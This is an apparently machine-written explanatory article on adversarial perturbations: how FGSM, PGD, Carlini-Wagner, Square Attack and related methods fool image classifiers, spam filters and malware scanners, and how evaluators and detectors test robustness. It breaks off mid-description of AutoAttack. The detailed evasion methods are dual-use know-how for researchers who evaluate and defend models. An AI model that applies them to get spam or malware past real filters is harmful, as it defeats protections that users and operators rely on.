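# Testing deep learning models with adversarial perturbations, and detecting such attacks

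## What adversarial perturbation tests are and how detection came out of them

An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an input that makes a machine learning model give a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to see can make a model replace a correct label with an absurd one. Spam filters, malware scanners and other machine learning systems have the same weakness. Evaluators create adversarial perturbations to find out how a model behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail. Developers also use them to build and test detectors, which flag or reject inputs that appear adversarial.

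Researchers in this area often use three public image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, showing ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes.

### How a small change alters the answer

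A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a row of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

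Suppose a network has only three classes, and a photograph of a panda produces logits of 2 for panda, 1 for gibbon and 0 for truck. Softmax raises the constant e to each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives 67% for panda, 24% for gibbon and 9% for truck. The loss measures how bad this output is, given the true label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the true class, here about 0.41. If someone alters the photograph so that the panda and gibbon logits swap, the probability of panda drops to 24% and the loss rises to about 1.41.

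Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attacker uses the input gradient, which gives, for each number in the image, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, finds the input gradient with little computation.

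Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using a photograph of a panda. They moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, according to the sign of the gradient. The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (University of Idaho, *Lecture 1 Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). A person sees no difference between the two images. The tiny changes add up because there are a great many of them and they all push the loss the same way.

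### Definition and distances

The definition in general use is the one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. Given a natural input x, a distance D and a small perturbation budget ε, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The budget is meant to be small enough that the change cannot alter what the picture shows, so a new label must be a mistake. Papers differ on whether the model must have classified x correctly. Otherwise the idea has changed little, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a natural example and a very small, well-crafted change to it.

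An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. In some applications, only one direction of error matters to the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants the model to classify a malicious program as harmless.

Most image work measures the size of a perturbation with one of three distances. For example, in an image of three pixels, each with brightness from 0 to 255, a perturbation might add 3 to the first pixel, leave the second unchanged and subtract 4 from the third.

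- L0 counts the changed pixels. Here it is 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, here 4.

The choice of distance affects what an attacker may do. Adding 5 to only one pixel gives the same L2 distance as before, but it changes fewer pixels and exceeds an L∞ budget of 4. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every number in the image at once. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and changing each by 4 keeps L∞ at 4 but raises L2 to about 222. A value of ε is therefore meaningless without the name of the distance. It also needs the pixel scale, since many papers divide brightness by 255 and work between 0 and 1.

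### From spam filters to deep networks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on this problem to 2004, well before deep learning, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied linear spam filters. These filters add up a weight for each word in a message. A spammer could get past one by misspelling a few "bad" words or adding a few "good" ones, while keeping the message readable.

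Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware scanner on a nonlinear model and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. But the attack suited linear classifiers, as Biggio and Roli point out, so its failure was weak evidence that the scanner would withstand an attack designed for its nonlinear model.

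*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues, 2013) soon presented such an attack, which followed the gradient of the classifier's score. The PDF scanner it targeted used counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because deleting objects tends to corrupt the file. At a setting that wrongly blocked 0.5% of legitimate files, five to ten additions got almost any malicious file past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their score was nearly flat in places and the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones allowed the attack to progress.

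Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, the team was trying to interpret what deep networks learn, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. They coined the term "adversarial examples" and found one very close to every image they tried, on every network they studied.

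These different aims led to different ways of measuring. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which shows how sensitive a model is. The security researchers limited how much the input could change and looked for the input within that limit that the model would misclassify most confidently. Biggio and colleagues reasoned that a slight adjustment of the threshold would easily stop an attacker who only just crosses the decision boundary, so a sensible attacker would go further.

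### Why ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to security

The standard way to score a classifier is to count its mistakes on test inputs it did not see in training. In the tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter note that this measure is limited because the inputs a system receives in use do not come from the same distribution as its training data. An attacker creates this difference deliberately, as when a spammer rewrites messages to get past a filter.

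Ordinary testing estimates an average of the loss L over typical inputs. A security test needs a different quantity, which Carlini and colleagues write as

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ],

where f is the model, y is the true label and the maximum runs over every x′ within the budget around x. The outer average is still over ordinary inputs, but for each of them the attacker picks the worst permitted version. Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly, so evaluators search for bad inputs and take the worst they find.

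Even a large number of random tests can miss a rare failure that an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding any failure, whereas an attacker who searches for one may find it at once. Szegedy and colleagues compared deliberate and random changes to MNIST images. For one small network, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 (on a scale from 0 to 1) caused errors on every image, while random noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3%. In another demonstration, they added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%.

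Simple models such as logistic regression fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks convincing only from the expected viewpoint.

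A network can be accurate on thousands of unseen images and still misclassify an input very close to each of them. Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation, that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image. They admitted that they did not know how often such inputs occur. Whether or not the explanation is right, high accuracy on a test set does not rule out failures close to the test images.

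### What the attacker knows, and what transfers

An attacker who knows more about the system can search for the worst input more easily. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be full probabilities or just the final label.

When a defence such as a detector protects the model, a further question is how much the attacker knows about the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten detectors, work with three levels:

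- The attacker is unaware of the defence and creates adversarial examples for the bare model. This is an oblivious attack.
- The attacker knows the defence's design and how its developers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
- The attacker also has the parameters, and can search for an input that fools the classifier and gets past the detector at the same time.

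The names for these levels can mislead readers. Carlini and Wagner call an attacker who is unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge", while Biggio and Roli use the same term for a black-box attacker who queries the system and learns from its answers. The second attacker can be far more dangerous. Carlini and colleagues regard resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defence as the bare minimum, which doesn't show whether the defence will survive a stronger attack. They add that Carlini and Wagner included this attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it, and now regret not saying so explicitly.

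An attacker who lacks a model's parameters can still attack it, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to create adversarial examples, and sends them to the target. Biggio and colleagues tried this on their PDF scanner, training the substitute on only 100 files that they labelled by querying the scanner. The attack worked almost as well as it did with full knowledge of the target.

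Perturbations that fool one network don't always fool another, though. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They made perturbations just large enough to fool one network every time. These fooled a differently sized network trained on the same half in 26.2% of cases, and a network trained on the other half in only 5.9%. The effect on that last network was modest, since random noise of about the same size caused 2.4% errors. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused under 3% errors. An attacker without access to the target network can often make up for it with a somewhat larger perturbation.

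### The turn to detection

Researchers proposed many defences meant to make models classify perturbed inputs correctly, but most did not work. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet succeeded, and that recent proposals had turned to the more limited goal of detecting adversarial examples and rejecting them.

Rejecting an adversarial input is useful even when nobody can recover the correct label. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ten classes of ImageNet. They give the example of a face recognition system that requests a human check when it detects a possible attack. A semi-autonomous machine could likewise switch off its autonomous mode and ask a person to take over.

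A detector can miss adversarial inputs or flag clean ones, so it needs two scores. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Carlini and Wagner warn that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that is 60% accurate might catch 20% of the attacks and flag no clean images, or it might catch every attack but reject 80% of the clean images, which would make the system useless.

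Perturbations now have three uses. Evaluators add them to inputs to see whether a model makes mistakes. Developers use them to train a detector. Metzen and colleagues, for example, made one perturbed copy of every training image, labelled each image as original or perturbed, and trained the detector to tell them apart. Evaluators then perturb fresh inputs to measure how many attacks the detector catches. If they create these perturbations without taking the detector into account, they test it only against an oblivious attacker, meaning one who doesn't know the detector is there.

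## Specifying the attacker and the pass condition

No test can show that a model is secure against every attacker, because an attacker without limits can always make it fail. Someone who controls the whole input to an image classifier could black out the picture. Evaluators therefore test a narrower claim that an experiment could disprove. They describe an attacker, limit what that attacker may do, and set the score the model needs to pass.

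### Writing the claim

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is a quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the share of spam that gets past a filter. Knowledge can include the training data, the features the classifier uses, its learning algorithm, its parameters and its answers to queries. Capability covers which inputs the attacker can change, which parts of them, and by how much. The framework assumes a rational attacker, so the evaluator can derive the best attack from the goal, knowledge and capability, then simulate it.

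*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adds the attacker's starting point and the order in which the attacker and defender act. Some attackers can submit any input they like, while others must work with one they did not choose. If attackers have to settle on a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and learn to recognise them. Attackers who can study the finished model are much harder to resist.

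A complete claim for a CIFAR-10 classifier might read as follows:

The attacker may change each pixel value in an image by up to 8/255, where values range from 0 to 1 and must stay in that range. The attacker tries to make the classifier give any wrong label. The attacker knows the classifier's design, parameters, training data and defences, and may query it and compute gradients without limit, but cannot choose the test image or alter the training data or parameters. The classifier passes if it correctly labels at least 85% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when they are unperturbed and at least 60% whatever such an attacker does.

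An L∞ budget of 8/255 is eight brightness levels in an 8-bit image, or about 3% of the range. Even if the attacker keeps to whole brightness levels, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can take up to 17 values. The claim therefore covers up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions of each image.

For a black-box attacker, the evaluator would set a query limit, such as 1,000 queries per image, and state whether each answer includes probabilities or only a label. A low limit is sometimes realistic because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture.

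The 60% is only an illustration. A sensible pass mark depends on how often attacks occur, because many defences make a model less accurate on clean inputs. If an attacker perturbs a share p of the inputs, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

Suppose an undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and a defended one has 85% and 50%. The defence loses 10 points on clean inputs and gains 50 on perturbed ones, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%, of inputs are perturbed. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which one defended model was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of cases. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake under attack does far more damage than an ordinary one, a defence can be worth using even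 when attacks are much rarer.

The claim includes a minimum clean accuracy for the same reason. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, warns that a large loss of clean accuracy may be unreasonable where attacks are unlikely and mistakes have minor consequences.

### Performance plotted against attack strength

A result at one budget doesn't show how the model performs at others. Evaluators can repeat the test at several budgets and plot performance against attack strength, which gives a security evaluation curve. The point at zero attack strength is the ordinary test score.

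Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for linear spam filters, which block a message when the weights of its words add up to a high enough total. The attacker knows every weight and may add or disguise up to a fixed number of words. The attacker can easily find the best attack by going through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest and making each change that lowers the total, until reaching the word limit.

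For example, suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and every message starts at −1. The word "free" adds 2, "winner" adds 1.5 and "meeting" subtracts 1.8. A message with "free" and "winner" scores 2.5. If the spammer disguises "free", the score drops to 0.5 and the filter still blocks the message. A second change, adding "meeting", lowers the score to −1.3 and the message gets through. A test that allowed only one change would have missed this attack.

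Eight spam filters were trained on 10,000 real emails and tested on the next 10,000. Each used either a support vector machine or logistic regression, with a vocabulary of 1,000 to 20,000 words. Performance was the area under the curve of true positives against false positives, counting only false positive rates up to 10%, because blocking legitimate email is a serious error. Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well. As the attacker was allowed to change more words, their performance fell at very different rates, and all of them failed completely somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words withstood the attack clearly best, which the test without an attack gave no reason to expect.

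The curves for two settings can also cross. Biggio and colleagues tested two settings of a network intrusion detector against an attacker who inserts malicious samples into its training data. One setting was slightly better without an attack but worse once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. If such an attack were likely, a designer who compared only the scores without an attack would choose the wrong setting.

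For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the evaluator could measure accuracy at perturbation sizes of 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The pass condition still applies at 8/255, but a reader who expects a weaker or stronger attacker can check the accuracy at other sizes. A model that barely passes at 8/255 and loses most of its accuracy at 9/255 is less reassuring than one whose accuracy declines slowly.

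### What a failed attack leaves open

Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 1,200 of the 10,000 original test images, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 2,500 of the rest. The classifier still gets 6,300 right, so its measured robust accuracy is 63%, which is above the pass mark. But the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. If a better attack finds them for another 500 images, the figure falls to 58% and the claim is false.

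In general,

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images the attack should have broken but did not.

The last term can't be negative, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. The 58% result is conclusive because anyone can save the perturbed images and run them through the model again, but a better attack could overturn the 63% result.

Someone deciding whether to rely on the model wants to know that its robust accuracy is at least 60%, which an upper bound cannot establish. Gilmer and colleagues describe reported robustness scores as potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction". They add that computing the exact figure is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Only a certified guarantee, a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label, gives a lower bound.

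Evaluations have often overestimated how well defences work. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three papers showed to be weaker than first reported. One of those papers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and got past seven of them. The original evaluations had failed to find adversarial examples that existed. An evaluator who reports a pass should therefore state which attacks failed and how much computation they used.

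### Whether real attackers behave this way

The CIFAR-10 claim is precise, but few real attackers would keep to its rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attackers would need a change that people cannot notice, and found no compelling example. The attackers they did find have other constraints:

- Someone illegally streaming a boxing match needs viewers to be able to follow it, but viewers will put up with obvious cropping.
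- People trying to get past a camera that looks for banned faces can wear any disguise that does not make the guards suspicious.
- A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show anything to its face recognition system.

The distances are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change as measured by all three distances.

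An attacker may not need a perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes the model makes a mistake. A defence that improves robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy makes a model more vulnerable to this attack.

They also tested a defence for MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had tried and failed to break within its L∞ budget of 0.3. They let the attacker change the background by any amount, but not the digit or the pixels next to it. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle often worked too. This attack used no knowledge of the model's parameters or training data, and took a median of six queries to find an error.

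Physical patches show the same gap. A patch is a printed pattern, such as a sticker, that an attacker puts on an object or elsewhere in the camera's view. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels would cover about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, but it could change each pixel value inside it by up to the full range, about 32 times the L∞ budget of 8/255. A model can satisfy the claim above and still fail against a patch. An L0 budget of 64 pixels is a closer match, but it lets the attacker scatter the changes, whereas a sticker covers one block and has to work from different angles and in different light. A claim about patches needs to state their size, shape and position, and the viewing conditions.

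Gilmer and colleagues doubt that even patches are the attacker's best option. Researchers have fooled classifiers with stickers on stop signs, but someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a sign could put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to handle missing signs even without an attacker.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a related objection in the title of a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team included people from universities and industry, and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see such a model's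 gradients, have no intended way to query it, and can't freely change the features of network traffic because those features depend on one another.

Defenders of small-norm tests can reply that the tests were never meant to imitate attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. A small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, so a computer can score thousands of answers without a person checking the images. Automatic scoring is much harder when an attacker may rewrite a message or redraw a background. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, still defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may later help security. He also argues that, for security, it matters whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models.

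The objection about gradients is weaker than the objection about budgets, because an evaluator uses gradients to find adversarial examples quickly, and those examples exist regardless of the search method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accounts for the objection by modelling an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, in an otherwise similar attack. An evaluator can change the search method this way without changing the rest of the claim.

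Small-norm tests work best as a minimum requirement. A model that fails one will also fail against any attacker who can make the same small changes and has at least as much knowledge as the test assumes. Passing is only weak evidence that the model will withstand attackers with different options. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences against small-norm attacks had not generalised to other threat models.

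Evaluators can extend the method to other kinds of change. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) measures the success of such attacks at several strengths. One attack adds artificial snow, with flakes that an algorithm adjusts to mislead the classifier. Light snow adjusted this way caused more errors than heavy random snow. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify any norm budget they choose, and to model a realistic attacker if they present a defence as a security measure.

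### EU law and NIST guidance

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the EU AI Act's requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include many used in biometrics, employment and education, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. These systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples.

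The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but specifies no distance, budget or minimum robust accuracy. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Developers' instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform future standards and benchmarks.

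These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

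*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of AI 100-2, the classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It calls attacks with adversarial examples "evasion". An evaluator can use these categories to describe the attacker in a written claim, but the guidance is voluntary. It does not set a pass mark or recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on what the system is for.

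## Creating the perturbations

To test a claim that a model withstands changes of up to ε to each input, the evaluator needs a way to find changes within that limit that make the model err. The evaluator can use the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent to estimate how often the model fails under this limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead estimates the smallest change that fools the model on a particular input.

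### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues created the panda example with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The evaluator then clips any value outside the valid pixel range.

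The FGSM formula comes from treating the loss as linear near x. If g is the gradient and η the perturbation, the loss at x + η is roughly L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ. Each term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the largest size the budget allows. If the loss were linear within the budget, no other perturbation of the allowed size could increase it more. FGSM also finds the worst case for logistic regression, because the loss depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs.

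A weighted sum also shows why such tiny changes matter. Suppose a model scores a CIFAR-10 image by multiplying each of its 3,072 numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker raises the numbers that have positive weights and lowers the others. Each change adds about 0.00063 to the score, and together they add

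3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

Now suppose the signs are random. Each number still moves by 8/255, but about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035.

The deliberate perturbation shifts the score √3,072, or about 55, times as much as typical random noise of the same size. If the clean score is 1 above the threshold, the attacker can easily push it below, but random noise would need to produce a shift of about 29 standard deviations. The gap widens as the number of input values grows, because the effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to that number, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root.

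FGSM is also effective against deep networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got a maxout network, a type of neural network, to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

Later evidence is mixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved gradually from original images to adversarial ones and found that the logit of the attacker's chosen class rose almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided such paths into the pieces on which a network is exactly linear, and found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Both findings can be right if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. But the gradient at the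 original image may no longer point the right way once the image has moved the full ε, so an attack that recalculates the gradient along the way should do better.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The update is

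xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. For an L∞ budget the attack works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Reset any number that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
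4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of steps, then start again from another random point.

If any run finds a misclassified image, the model fails on that input. If a pixel starts at its original value of 0.5, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, it reaches its limit after four steps and stays there as long as the gradient keeps its sign. If the sign flips, the pixel moves back, a correction that FGSM can't make.

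Random restarts matter because the search only climbs from its current point and can stop at a minor peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find inputs with a much higher loss than PGD does, although they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

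They also used PGD for adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks at a budget of 8/255. Stronger attacks later lowered this only to about 44%, so PGD had estimated this network's robustness well. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

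### The smallest successful change

The linear model above fails when the attacker can lower its score by 1. This requires changing each number in the image by 1/(3,072 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0163, or about 4.15/255. A test with a fixed budget of 5/255 would therefore find an adversarial example for this image, but a budget of 4/255 would be too small. To measure how close the image is to the boundary, the tester has to search for the smallest change that makes the model fail.

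For a deep network nobody can calculate this distance so simply. Carlini and Wagner turn it into a problem that ordinary optimisation software can handle. For a chosen target class t, their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( largest other logit − logit of t, −κ ).

Minimizing the squared distance keeps the change small, and minimizing f pushes the model towards choosing t. With the logits from the earlier example (2 for panda, 1 for gibbon, 0 for truck) and gibbon as the target, f is 2 − 1 = 1. It drops to zero when the gibbon logit equals the panda logit. f stops falling there if the confidence margin κ is 0, but if κ is 3, it keeps falling until the gibbon logit leads by 3.

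The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. They ran 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser. That is up to 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, compared with one for FGSM. However, 1,000 steps per round were usually enough to get close to the best result.

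Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, but repeatedly clipping them to that range can disrupt an optimiser like Adam. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids clipping by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. Image files store brightness only as whole numbers, and rounding can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if necessary, adjust individual pixels until the attack works again.

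Using logits made a large difference. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST cases with random targets. When combined with the tanh formula, three versions based on probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases, while the logit version always succeeded. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded, but its average L2 distance was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit version. A confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original image and then change very quickly, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

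Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. In published tests, it had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new, stronger attacks found adversarial examples for every image tested.

DeepFool is older and faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and has a similar aim. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes. The new label can be any wrong one, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack targets a particular label.

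An evaluator can use the distances from either attack to estimate robust accuracy at several budgets. If the attack finds a successful change of L2 size 0.5 or less for 300 of 1,000 correctly classified images, the model is robust on at most 700 of them at that budget. One set of distances gives the whole security evaluation curve, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. But each distance is also an upper bound on the smallest successful change, because a better search might find a smaller one.

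### Attacks without access to the gradients

Black-box attackers cannot compute the target's gradients, but they can attack a substitute model and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the target. A larger κ makes transfer more likely because it requires examples to fool the substitute by a wider margin. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence examples from an ordinary network to fool a distilled one.

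Testing with transfer attacks usually underestimates what a white-box attacker can do. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy under white-box attacks kept 64% under transfer and other black-box attacks, so testing with only black-box attacks would have overstated its robustness by 18 points. Occasionally transfer works better. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM examples, new FGSM examples computed on that network fooled it 17.9% of the time, while examples computed on the original network fooled it 19.6% of the time.

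Score-based attacks query the target model directly and use the probabilities or logits it returns. One approach estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing one pixel value at a time would take more than 3,000 queries per gradient.

Square Attack needs no gradient estimate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, search at random instead. Each step picks a square patch of the image, changes the perturbation inside it and queries the model. The attack tries to lower a margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

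score of the true class − highest score of any other class.

The attack keeps a change if it lowers the margin and discards it otherwise. A negative margin means the model has made a mistake. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the squares shrink during the search and that every step uses the full budget. Early steps therefore test broad changes, and later ones refine the details.

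On ImageNet, Square Attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best comparable earlier attack. It sometimes beat white-box attacks, even though it uses less information. Gradient masking, a defence that only makes gradients useless, doesn't stop it.

When a system returns only a label, an attacker can use a decision-based attack such as the Boundary Attack, which Zarras and colleagues (2025) describe in *Testing the limits*. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, rejecting any move that restores the correct label. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it searches for a small successful change, but each query shows only whether the model still misclassifies the latest image.

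### AutoAttack

With so many attacks and settings to choose from, a developer can easily run a weak test by accident. A badly chosen step size, for example, makes an attack fail more often, which makes the defence look better. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy loss as two common causes of its failure. They also found that most papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it, so a defence could pass by blocking only that kind of attack.

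Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, which let it explore the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

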